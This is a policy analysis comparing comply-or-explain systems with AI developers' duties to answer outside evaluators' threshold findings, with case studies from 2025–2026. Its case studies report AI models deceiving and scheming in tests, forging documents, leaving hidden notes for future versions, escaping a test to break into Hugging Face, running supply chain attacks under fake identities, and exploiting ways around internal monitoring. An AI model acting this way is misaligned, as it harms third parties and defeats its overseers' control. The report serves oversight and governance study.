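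| Recipients | Public bodies, companies and individuals | Public bodies and companies | Public bodies only |
| Who must reply | Every recipient | Some federal authorities, including the Secretary of Transportation, but not companies | Every recipient |
| Deadline | 56 days, which the coroner can extend | 90 days by law for the Secretary; the NTSB asks others for the same, or 30 days if urgent | Set in each recommendation |
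| Publication | Usually both report and reply, with redactions | Recommendations, replies and status in a public database | Summary of the assessment, if the recommendation is public |
| Grading by the issuing body | None | Acceptable or unacceptable, with several variations | Five grades for action and two for inaction |
| Escalation | List of non-responders; coroner may forward a poor reply to a regulator | Further requests, then a report to Congress | Notice to the Parliament and Council; possible hearing |

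Coroners' reports have the shortest standard deadline for a reply and the weakest follow-up. The NTSB and the ESRB both judge the reply, and both can accept a good reason for refusing. Judging replies probably discourages evasive answers, although the three systems differ in too many other ways to prove it. For example, the NTSB has specialist investigators who can pursue a recommendation for years, whereas a coroner must stop once the report is sent.

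None of the three both requires companies to reply and judges their replies. Coroners can require a company to reply but can't judge the reply. The NTSB judges companies' replies but can't require them, and its headline figures don't separate companies from public bodies. The ESRB does both, but only for public authorities.

This limits what we can learn about companies from the ESRB's results. A financial regulator doesn't usually lose customers by following a recommendation, and it has to keep working with the institutions that assess it. A critical report to the Parliament may therefore worry it more than it would worry a company with a profitable product to sell. But public bodies are not especially diligent either, as the Ministry of Justice and the US rail regulator have shown.

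The NTSB's dealings with manufacturers are probably the closest match to an AI developer's situation after a threshold finding, but the AI developer could have more to lose. De Havilland Canada had to revise a manual and send out a notice for an aircraft already in service, whereas a frontier developer might have to delay its most valuable model while competitors released theirs.

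## What must AI developers already explain?

Frontier developers already have to justify many of their safety decisions, especially in the EU. But neither the EU's rules nor California's clearly require them to explain why they rejected an external evaluator's finding. The EU's code of practice for AI models comes closest by requiring a developer to report whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision to go ahead. That report goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

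Duties to explain a departure from the developer's own policy are more common, but they don't always cover the rejection of an external finding. If the policy lets the developer decide whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer can reject an evaluator's finding and still fully comply with the policy.

### Follow the EU code or show another way

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models. Under Article 55, these developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15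 million, whichever is higher.

Article 55 is very general, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code with more detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its chapter on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

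A developer that doesn't follow the code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects such a developer to report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to explain how they satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis comparing the developer's measures with those in the code. xAI has to justify its approach to transparency and copyright this way, and Meta would have to justify its approach to safety as well for any model that Article 55 covers.

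The EU code looks a lot like comply or explain, but a developer that departs from it has to do more than give reasons. A British company that explains why it is keeping a long-serving chair has met its legal duty, even if its reasons are weak. An AI developer that departs from the EU code still has to meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way, and the AI Office can decide that it hasn't. The Commission can then require further safeguards or order the developer to recall the model.

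The Commission also discourages developers from departing from the code. It warns that those outside it may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. It may also reduce a fine for a developer that has kept to the code's commitments. This pressure comes from the regulator that judges the explanations, whereas in the UK it is investors and proxy advisers who press companies to comply with the Corporate Governance Code.

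The public doesn't see these explanations. Developers send their documents through a platform that the European Commission describes as confidential, and the Commission must protect trade secrets and public security. Outsiders therefore can't review the quality of these explanations the way the FRC reviews those of British companies.

### When the EU code requires an external evaluator

Developers that sign the safety chapter must have qualified external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. There are two exceptions.

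The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no other known feature that would materially increase the risk. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship generally shouldn't. The developer makes this judgment itself and has to justify it to the AI Office.

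The second exception applies when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable is available, it can go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, although the developer has some control over how attractive the job is.

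If a developer appoints evaluators, it must give them adequate access, information and time. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, providing access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. These rules matter for any later disagreement, because a developer that gave its evaluator three days and a heavily restricted model would have little basis for complaining that the results were unreliable.

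The European Commission accepts that external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent. It plans to take this into account when it enforces the rules. A developer facing an unwelcome threshold finding could also quote the Commission on this point in its defence.

The code also requires developers to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, except for models that count as similarly safe or safer. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. So even if a developer doesn't disclose a disagreement before release, an outside tester may later publish a similar finding about the same model.

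### What the developer reports when it disagrees

In the earlier example, the evaluator puts a new model above a cyberattack threshold and the developer puts it just below. Under the EU code, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using risk levels it defines itself and a safety margin that allows for errors in its testing. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

This is stricter than comply or explain in one respect, because a developer that accepts that the risk is too high can't release the model anyway with an explanation. To release it, the developer has to conclude either that the evaluator was wrong or that its own safeguards make the risk acceptable. But the evaluator's conclusion doesn't bind the developer, so this restriction depends on the developer's own judgment of the risk.

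The developer then sets out its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- an account of how the developer decided to proceed, including "whether and how" input from external evaluators informed the decision
- all the test results that are relevant to understanding the risks
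- any available reports by the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow

In most cases this should be enough for the AI Office to notice a disagreement. It is less clear that the developer has to explain the disagreement. The developer could write that it considered the evaluator's results but gave more weight to its own. That would describe how the evaluator's input informed the decision without giving a reason for rejecting it. The AI Office could reply that a justification isn't "detailed" if it ignores contrary evidence, and the Office has the power to ask for more. I think this is a duty to explain how the evaluator influenced the decision, which is weaker than a duty to respond to the evaluator's finding.

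A developer's safety framework must describe how input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions to proceed, but this requirement expressly excludes independent evaluations. The developer can therefore wait to see an evaluation's finding before deciding how much weight to give it.

The timetable could also leave the AI Office with the developer's side of a disagreement but not the evaluator's for about three weeks, while the public is already using the model. The AI Office should have access to the Model Report by the time the developer puts the model on the market. But if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the developer's reasons for proceeding but need not include the evaluators' reports.

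A developer might not have to file a Model Report for a model it uses only inside the company. It must find the risk acceptable during development and internal use, but it has to file a report only if it places the model on the market.

Findings that arrive after release are somewhat better covered. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined, for example by evidence that its risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A convincing threshold finding would seem to qualify. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and then five business days to give it to the AI Office. With some exceptions, it must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

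The public gets much less. Developers must publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. It doesn't have to include the evaluator's conclusion or the developer's reasons for going ahead.

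### Explaining a departure from a rule or a policy

Two rules in the EU code work more like the UK Code's provisions. The first, on security, lists specific measures to protect a model from theft, such as keeping a secure register of every device and location where the model is stored. A developer can use a different measure, for example because its computer systems are unusual, but the alternative must achieve the same objective, and the developer must justify it in the Model Report. The objective is like a principle in the UK Code, and each listed measure is like a provision.

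The other concerns the developer's own safety framework. At least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, the developer must assess whether it has followed the framework. The assessment must cover "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence", but nobody outside the company automatically receives it. The developer must send the AI Office its framework and any updates within five business days, and that rule doesn't mention the assessment, so the AI Office would probably have to ask for it.

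A developer that ignored a threshold finding would have nothing to report here unless its framework required it to follow such findings. If the framework leaves the decision to the company's executives, the company has followed the framework as long as they made a decision.

### California's SB 53

California relies more on publication. Its main law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review this framework every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

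Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. The report must include the results of catastrophic risk assessments and describe any involvement of third-party evaluators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* suggests that every frontier developer must publish the assessment results and the evaluators' role, while ZwillGen reads the law as requiring this only of large frontier developers. ZwillGen is probably right, because the assessments are those a company carries out under its framework, and only large developers must have a framework.

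A developer could satisfy the "involvement" requirement just by naming the evaluator and describing what it tested. It doesn't have to hire an evaluator at all. If it does, it has to publish its own assessment results, but the law doesn't separately require it to publish the evaluator's conclusion or say why it disagreed. Developers can also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a dispute over a model's ability to help with cyberattacks could easily involve all four.

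SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that loosened its threshold after an evaluator found that a model had crossed it would therefore have to justify the change in public. It would not have to do so if it kept the threshold and disputed the finding, which gives developers a reason to dispute the facts rather than admit that they want a looser rule.

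The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This might apply to a developer that claimed its evaluators had found nothing of concern when they had. It wouldn't help much with vague statements, which UK experience suggests are the more common problem. The Act provides for civil penalties, according to *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

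SB 53 also covers internal use. Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but need not publish them. This covers some cases that the EU's Model Report misses, although the office is an emergency agency rather than a specialist AI regulator.

### California's SB 813 and voluntary audits

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state has judged competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the responsible state agency has until January 2028 to work out the criteria.

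The law could make it harder for developers to dismiss state-approved external evaluators as unqualified. The agency must consider evaluators' expertise and independence, and develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend or end the designation of those that fall short. An organisation may accept payment from the developer it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors.

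The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), specifies that the new chapter doesn't require any developer to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The chapter also doesn't require developers to answer an organisation's findings. The organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance, rather than on what they found in particular models.

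Developers may still want an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, evidence that the developer was audited to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive. This rewards the developer for having the audit, whether or not it acted on the results. But a court could also ask what the auditor found, and a warning the developer ignored might hurt its case. That risk could discourage some developers from seeking an honest opinion.

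Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which would give developers regular outside findings to respond to, but a yearly audit can easily miss the weeks when a company decides whether to release a model. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, centres on published safety policies and incident reports. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignored an auditor under it would be breaking its commitment but not the law.

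### Who receives the explanation

Developers give the AI Office fuller reasoning under the EU code, but the documents they publish under California's law are more accessible to the public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine draws the same contrast but overstates it, since the EU code also requires some public summaries. The table lists the main duties.

| Duty | What the developer must explain | Who receives it | Public? | Timing |
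|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for developers outside the code | How their own measures satisfy the Act | AI Office | No | Ongoing, with further requests possible |
| EU code, Model Report | Why the risk is acceptable, and whether and how evaluators informed the decision | AI Office | Summary only, where necessary | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| EU code, framework assessment | Failures to follow the developer's own framework | No automatic recipient | No | At least yearly after release |
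| SB 53, transparency report | Results of risk assessments and evaluators' involvement | The public | Yes, with redactions | By release |
| SB 53, internal use | Catastrophic risk from using models internally | Office of Emergency Services | No | Separate from any release |
| SB 53, change of framework | Why the developer changed its policy | The public | Yes, with redactions | Within 30 days of the change |
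| SB 813 | Nothing | None | None | None |

None of these would give the public much help in learning why a developer overruled its evaluator. The Model Report comes closest to including an explanation, but the relevant part can stay confidential. The SB 53 report is public, but the developer can leave the explanation out.

### The companies' own policies

Where the law leaves the decision to the developer, its safety framework determines who inside the company makes it. The frameworks that the three leading developers published in 2025 all assigned it to company leaders or internal governance bodies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal safety group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the final decision. The group could ask for an independent expert's opinion as part of the evidence. Under Anthropic's policy of May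 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 left the decision to the company's own governance bodies.

All three companies treated an outside view as evidence to consider, but none promised to publish its reasons if it rejected an evaluator's finding.

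OpenAI has promised something close to comply-or-explain in a different situation. It said that if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, it might relax its own requirements but would publicly acknowledge the change. This promise doesn't cover disagreements with an evaluator, because OpenAI could reject a finding without relaxing any requirement.

A company can also withdraw a promise of this kind by rewriting its policy, and Anthropic has already replaced its 2025 version. SB 53 now requires large developers to publicly justify material changes to their frameworks, so a company would find it harder to quietly drop a promise in its framework to respond to threshold findings, though making that promise would still be voluntary.

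## How have AI developers answered unfavourable outside findings?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published unfavourable findings by outside evaluators. Their replies have ranged from several paragraphs of reasons to a short press statement. In none of these cases did the developer clearly override a finding about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The closest case was in November 2026, when METR thought it plausible that some of Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

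Most of the findings describe what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network, or how it tends to behave, such as deceiving its users. They don't include advice on what the developer should do. The developer has something to comply with only if the evaluator adds advice or the developer's own framework attaches a consequence to the result. Advice not to release a model is rare, and only the first case below includes any.

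### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, to examine an early version. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malicious software, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later versions of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and didn't believe the model could cause a catastrophe this way. It still advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally".

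Anthropic quoted the advice in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanied the release. The passage is about a quarter of the way through the 120-page document, but journalists soon found it. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned the advice on 23 May.

Anthropic agreed with most of Apollo's findings. It said its own staff had seen similar behaviour and called the increase over an earlier model "highly concerning". Its main explanation was that the early version obeyed harmful instructions far too readily, and that in most tests Apollo had told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". It also pointed out that the scenarios were artificial, which made the absolute level of risk hard to judge. Anthropic then changed the model's training, partly by restoring a set of examples it had left out by mistake, and released a later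 version.

Apollo advised against an early version and Anthropic released a later one, so this wasn't an override. The weak point is that Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the version it released. It relied on its own similar scenarios and concluded that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use. One contributor to the forum discussion *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a strange choice not to bring Apollo back. That criticism seems fair, since a company that has just fixed a problem isn't the best judge of whether the fix worked. Anthropic's reply also doesn't address Apollo's advice about internal use, so readers can't tell whether its staff were using the early version for their own work.

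In the same year, OpenAI described a better arrangement, in which the outside evaluator tested a second time, as did not happen in the Apollo case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, looked for ways around the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. According to OpenAI, AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again. The work ran from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. This account is OpenAI's alone.

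### METR at Anthropic and across the industry

In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR reports that the researcher found several new vulnerabilities. A developer needs to fix flaws like these and has little reason to dispute them. In this case, a member of Anthropic's staff had proposed the exercise.

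METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think they could make one that would withstand serious countermeasures, but it expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

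METR's assessment gave the four companies little to answer individually. It covered their internal use of AI in general rather than one model before release, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. In its summary, METR recommends regular outside assessments across the industry, which a company could support without changing its current models.

A developer can also respond by revising its own risk assessment. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, first in a version from 11 February and then in a revision METR received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match, and said it would publish a new review if any further changes materially affected its opinion. This makes it harder for a developer to publish a different report from the one its evaluator reviewed.

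### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

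OpenAI did stop some work that summer. It says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it introduced strict controls on training and testing after the incident, and strengthened them when it realised that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own framework. It then paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. This is the clearest example of a developer restricting its own work, but OpenAI attributes the decision to the incident and its own assessment of Astra, rather than to anything METR or Redwood told it.

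The two organisations also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or get around security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

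The public learned of the review on 22 October, ten weeks after it ended and seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Some delay is sensible, because publishing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. But the public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI commented publicly that the findings "helped strengthen safeguards", which could be said of almost any security review. OpenAI had accepted the findings, so it had no departure to justify, but it could still have said whether there were any weaknesses outside its production safeguards and, if so, when it would fix them.

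### AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 to see whether it would respect the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. It gave the model a difficult challenge in a simulated environment, where it could not reach real people or systems. Internet access seemed to be on by accident, and earlier attempts appeared to have failed. Astra sometimes responded with a supply chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and tried to slip malicious code into their projects.

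Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra of 12% (60 of 499 runs) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and 2 of 500 runs when the instructions were clearer. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the 29.2% and 12% figures may come from different tests.

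Astra often noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded this, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. AISI still thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It noted that OpenAI's normal safeguards, which it had switched off for the tests, are designed to block this behaviour, and said that isolating and monitoring the model might also be necessary. Neither account mentions any advice against release.

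OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these findings on the day it released the model, but it made them easy to miss. The summary at the top of the card describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope, but doesn't mention that AISI had found the opposite in one kind of test. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, makes a similar complaint about the launch announcement, in which OpenAI said that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had.

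OpenAI said it went ahead because its alignment tests, taken together, showed Astra respecting restrictions more often than Sol. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be right, because a model might behave better than its predecessor in everyday coding and worse when it is stuck on a hacking exercise. But the part of the card on AISI's findings doesn't offer this or any other explanation, and OpenAI in effect gave more weight to its own tests.

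Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo warned against reading much into such low rates, because it had so little time and Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI published this warning with the results. Although Apollo was free to decline to reassure the public, OpenAI was not obliged to give it more time.

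### AISI's test on a simulated company network

AISI published another result on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

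This finding was about capability, and AISI attached many caveats to it. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The official advice that followed was for organisations that might be attacked. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told them to revisit their risk assessments. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level for cyber risk, so it had no reason to dispute that the model was dangerous without safeguards.

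The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards and requires an extra security review for broader access. The reply is relevant because AISI tested the model without those protections. But OpenAI said only that they reduce the risk of misuse, not how much risk remains.

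### METR and Anthropic's early-warning threshold

The November case concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and its August 2026 Risk Report covered the risks from automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

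METR had unusually good evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, it investigated for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, although people are not very good at judging their own productivity gains.

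Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the investigation and Anthropic's policy, it "looks like" the company has already crossed the threshold. This was her own view, and she was describing the situation in the autumn, whereas METR's review covered the models of mid-July.

In its review, METR called it plausible that the threshold had been crossed but did not conclude that it had. METR also agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, so it gave no reason to pause. Anthropic's August report appeared before METR's review, so it can't count as a reply. A proper reply would explain what Anthropic counts as dramatic and why its July models fell short of that.

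Outsiders would find it hard to judge such a reply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Two honest teams could therefore easily reach different conclusions about the threshold.

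Many evaluations don't assess whether a developer has complied with its own thresholds, so the developer has no such finding to answer, even when the evaluator has collected the right evidence. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, but said the work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

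### The replies compared

The table shows, for each of four replies, whether the developer named the finding, gave its reasons, stated the remaining risk and set a date for action. This test is shorter than the FRC's, which has five criteria.

| Reply | Names the finding | Gives reasons | States the remaining risk | Sets a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Apollo, May 2025 | Yes, and quotes the advice | Yes, in some detail | Mostly, and admits it has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model | No, but made changes before release |
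| OpenAI to AISI on supply chain attacks, September 2026 | Yes, but not in the summary | Only a general comparison with its previous model | Partly, in its wider discussion of alignment and monitoring | No |
| OpenAI to METR and Redwood, October 2026 | Only in general terms | Had accepted the findings | No | No, but says it has made the main fixes |
| OpenAI to AISI on the simulated network, December 2026 | Yes | Yes, briefly | No | No |

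Anthropic's reply is the oldest and the best. It was also the easiest to write, because Anthropic could agree with Apollo about the early version and say it had fixed most of the problem. OpenAI's reply in September 2026 was harder to write, because AISI's result conflicted with OpenAI's claim that Astra was better behaved than Sol. OpenAI largely did not address the conflict.

The missing dates matter more for Astra than in cases where the developer has already acted, because AISI still didn't know how far the simulation had affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI could have promised to respond once the follow-up experiments were complete.

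### Access, time and the right to publish

Evaluators worked under very different terms in these cases.

| Evaluation | Time | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo on GPT-6 Astra | 3 days | Results appeared in OpenAI's own system card |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days of model access | Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
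| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | 3 weeks | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | 4 weeks | Companies could redact or withdraw, but had no right to approve the report |
| METR on research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so |

An evaluator's right to disclose redactions is particularly valuable. Anthropic removed a great deal from METR's November report, but readers know this and can treat the conclusions with suitable caution. Readers of the October summary about OpenAI had no assurance that they would be told about any redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

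Formal rights don't make evaluators fully independent, because evaluators want developers to invite them back. METR says in its Frontier Risk Report that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it was fairly selective about which redactions to challenge. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. These are reasonable editorial decisions, but an evaluator with a legal right of access might have made some of them differently.

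Financial ties can create a similar problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

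### Findings that never become public

METR let companies leave the Frontier Risk Report project silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Four companies took part in the published report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew. Developers can also commission tests that outsiders never hear about.

Cases that never became public could make developers look better or worse. One company might have concealed a serious warning and released its model anyway. Another might have delayed a release for two months after a warning and told nobody. Such a delay is what a threshold finding is supposed to achieve, but it would not be counted because there would be no public record of it.

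Openness can also make a developer look worse than a more secretive competitor. Critics could attack Anthropic over Apollo's advice because Anthropic had published it, whereas a company that never hired Apollo had no such advice to disclose. Similarly, British companies seemed to follow the Code less when they became more honest about executive pensions. Google and Meta appear here only in an industry-wide report that does not compare companies, so the lack of individual cases against them is weak evidence about their safety.

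The cases show that a developer can publish awkward findings promptly, even on the day of a release, but not how often developers overrule evaluators or whether a duty to explain would change their decisions. No developer in these cases had to choose in public between releasing a valuable model and obeying an evaluator who had clearly concluded that the model was over the threshold.

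## Could developers depart from threshold findings on the same terms?

A comply-or-explain rule would suit some threshold findings, mainly those where the developer can quickly undo a mistake and the evaluator can check the developer's reasons. It would work poorly for findings about catastrophic harm, because a developer keeps much of the profit from going ahead while other people bear most of the risk. The developer can therefore gain from a departure that does far more harm than good.

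### The case for letting developers depart

Evaluators make mistakes, and under a binding rule some of those mistakes would delay safe models. A threshold finding is usually a judgement about what a model could do outside the setting in which it was tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, thinks that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

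A finding can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. If a finding resulted from a faulty filter that the developer has since replaced, the developer has a good reason to go ahead before the evaluator returns.

Thresholds may be badly drawn. Developers write their own, sometimes long before they have a model that could reach them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that a fixed trigger only moves discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger. They also warn that a company could accept an outsider's power to stop it and then write the list of triggers so that the power never applies. A developer that is free to depart from a threshold finding has less reason to do this, so it may set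 its thresholds more honestly.

Sometimes the developer will have a different safeguard that works equally well. For example, its framework might require a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, but the developer may reduce the risk just as much by instead offering the model only to a few laboratories it has vetted.

Evaluators might also speak more freely if their findings didn't bind anyone. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face incident. They had this worry even though the report couldn't stop anything. An evaluator whose finding could halt a product worth billions would probably feel more pressure to give the developer the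 benefit of the doubt.

Regulators with drastic powers can be reluctant to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss financial regulator had raised concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one.

The argument about candour is weaker than it looks, though, because METR and Redwood were worried about access, and under a comply-or-explain rule they would still need developers to grant it. A legal right of access would address that worry more directly.

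Some researchers who favour outside reviews would not make every adverse result binding. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* considers what a company should do when a reviewer finds that it has broken its own framework. Even the most demanding approach it suggests would only delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas. Under a less demanding option, the company could act only on the findings it agrees with. But the paper's example of a key area is the process for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, so its authors may want the most caution with threshold findings.

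### Readers who bear the loss

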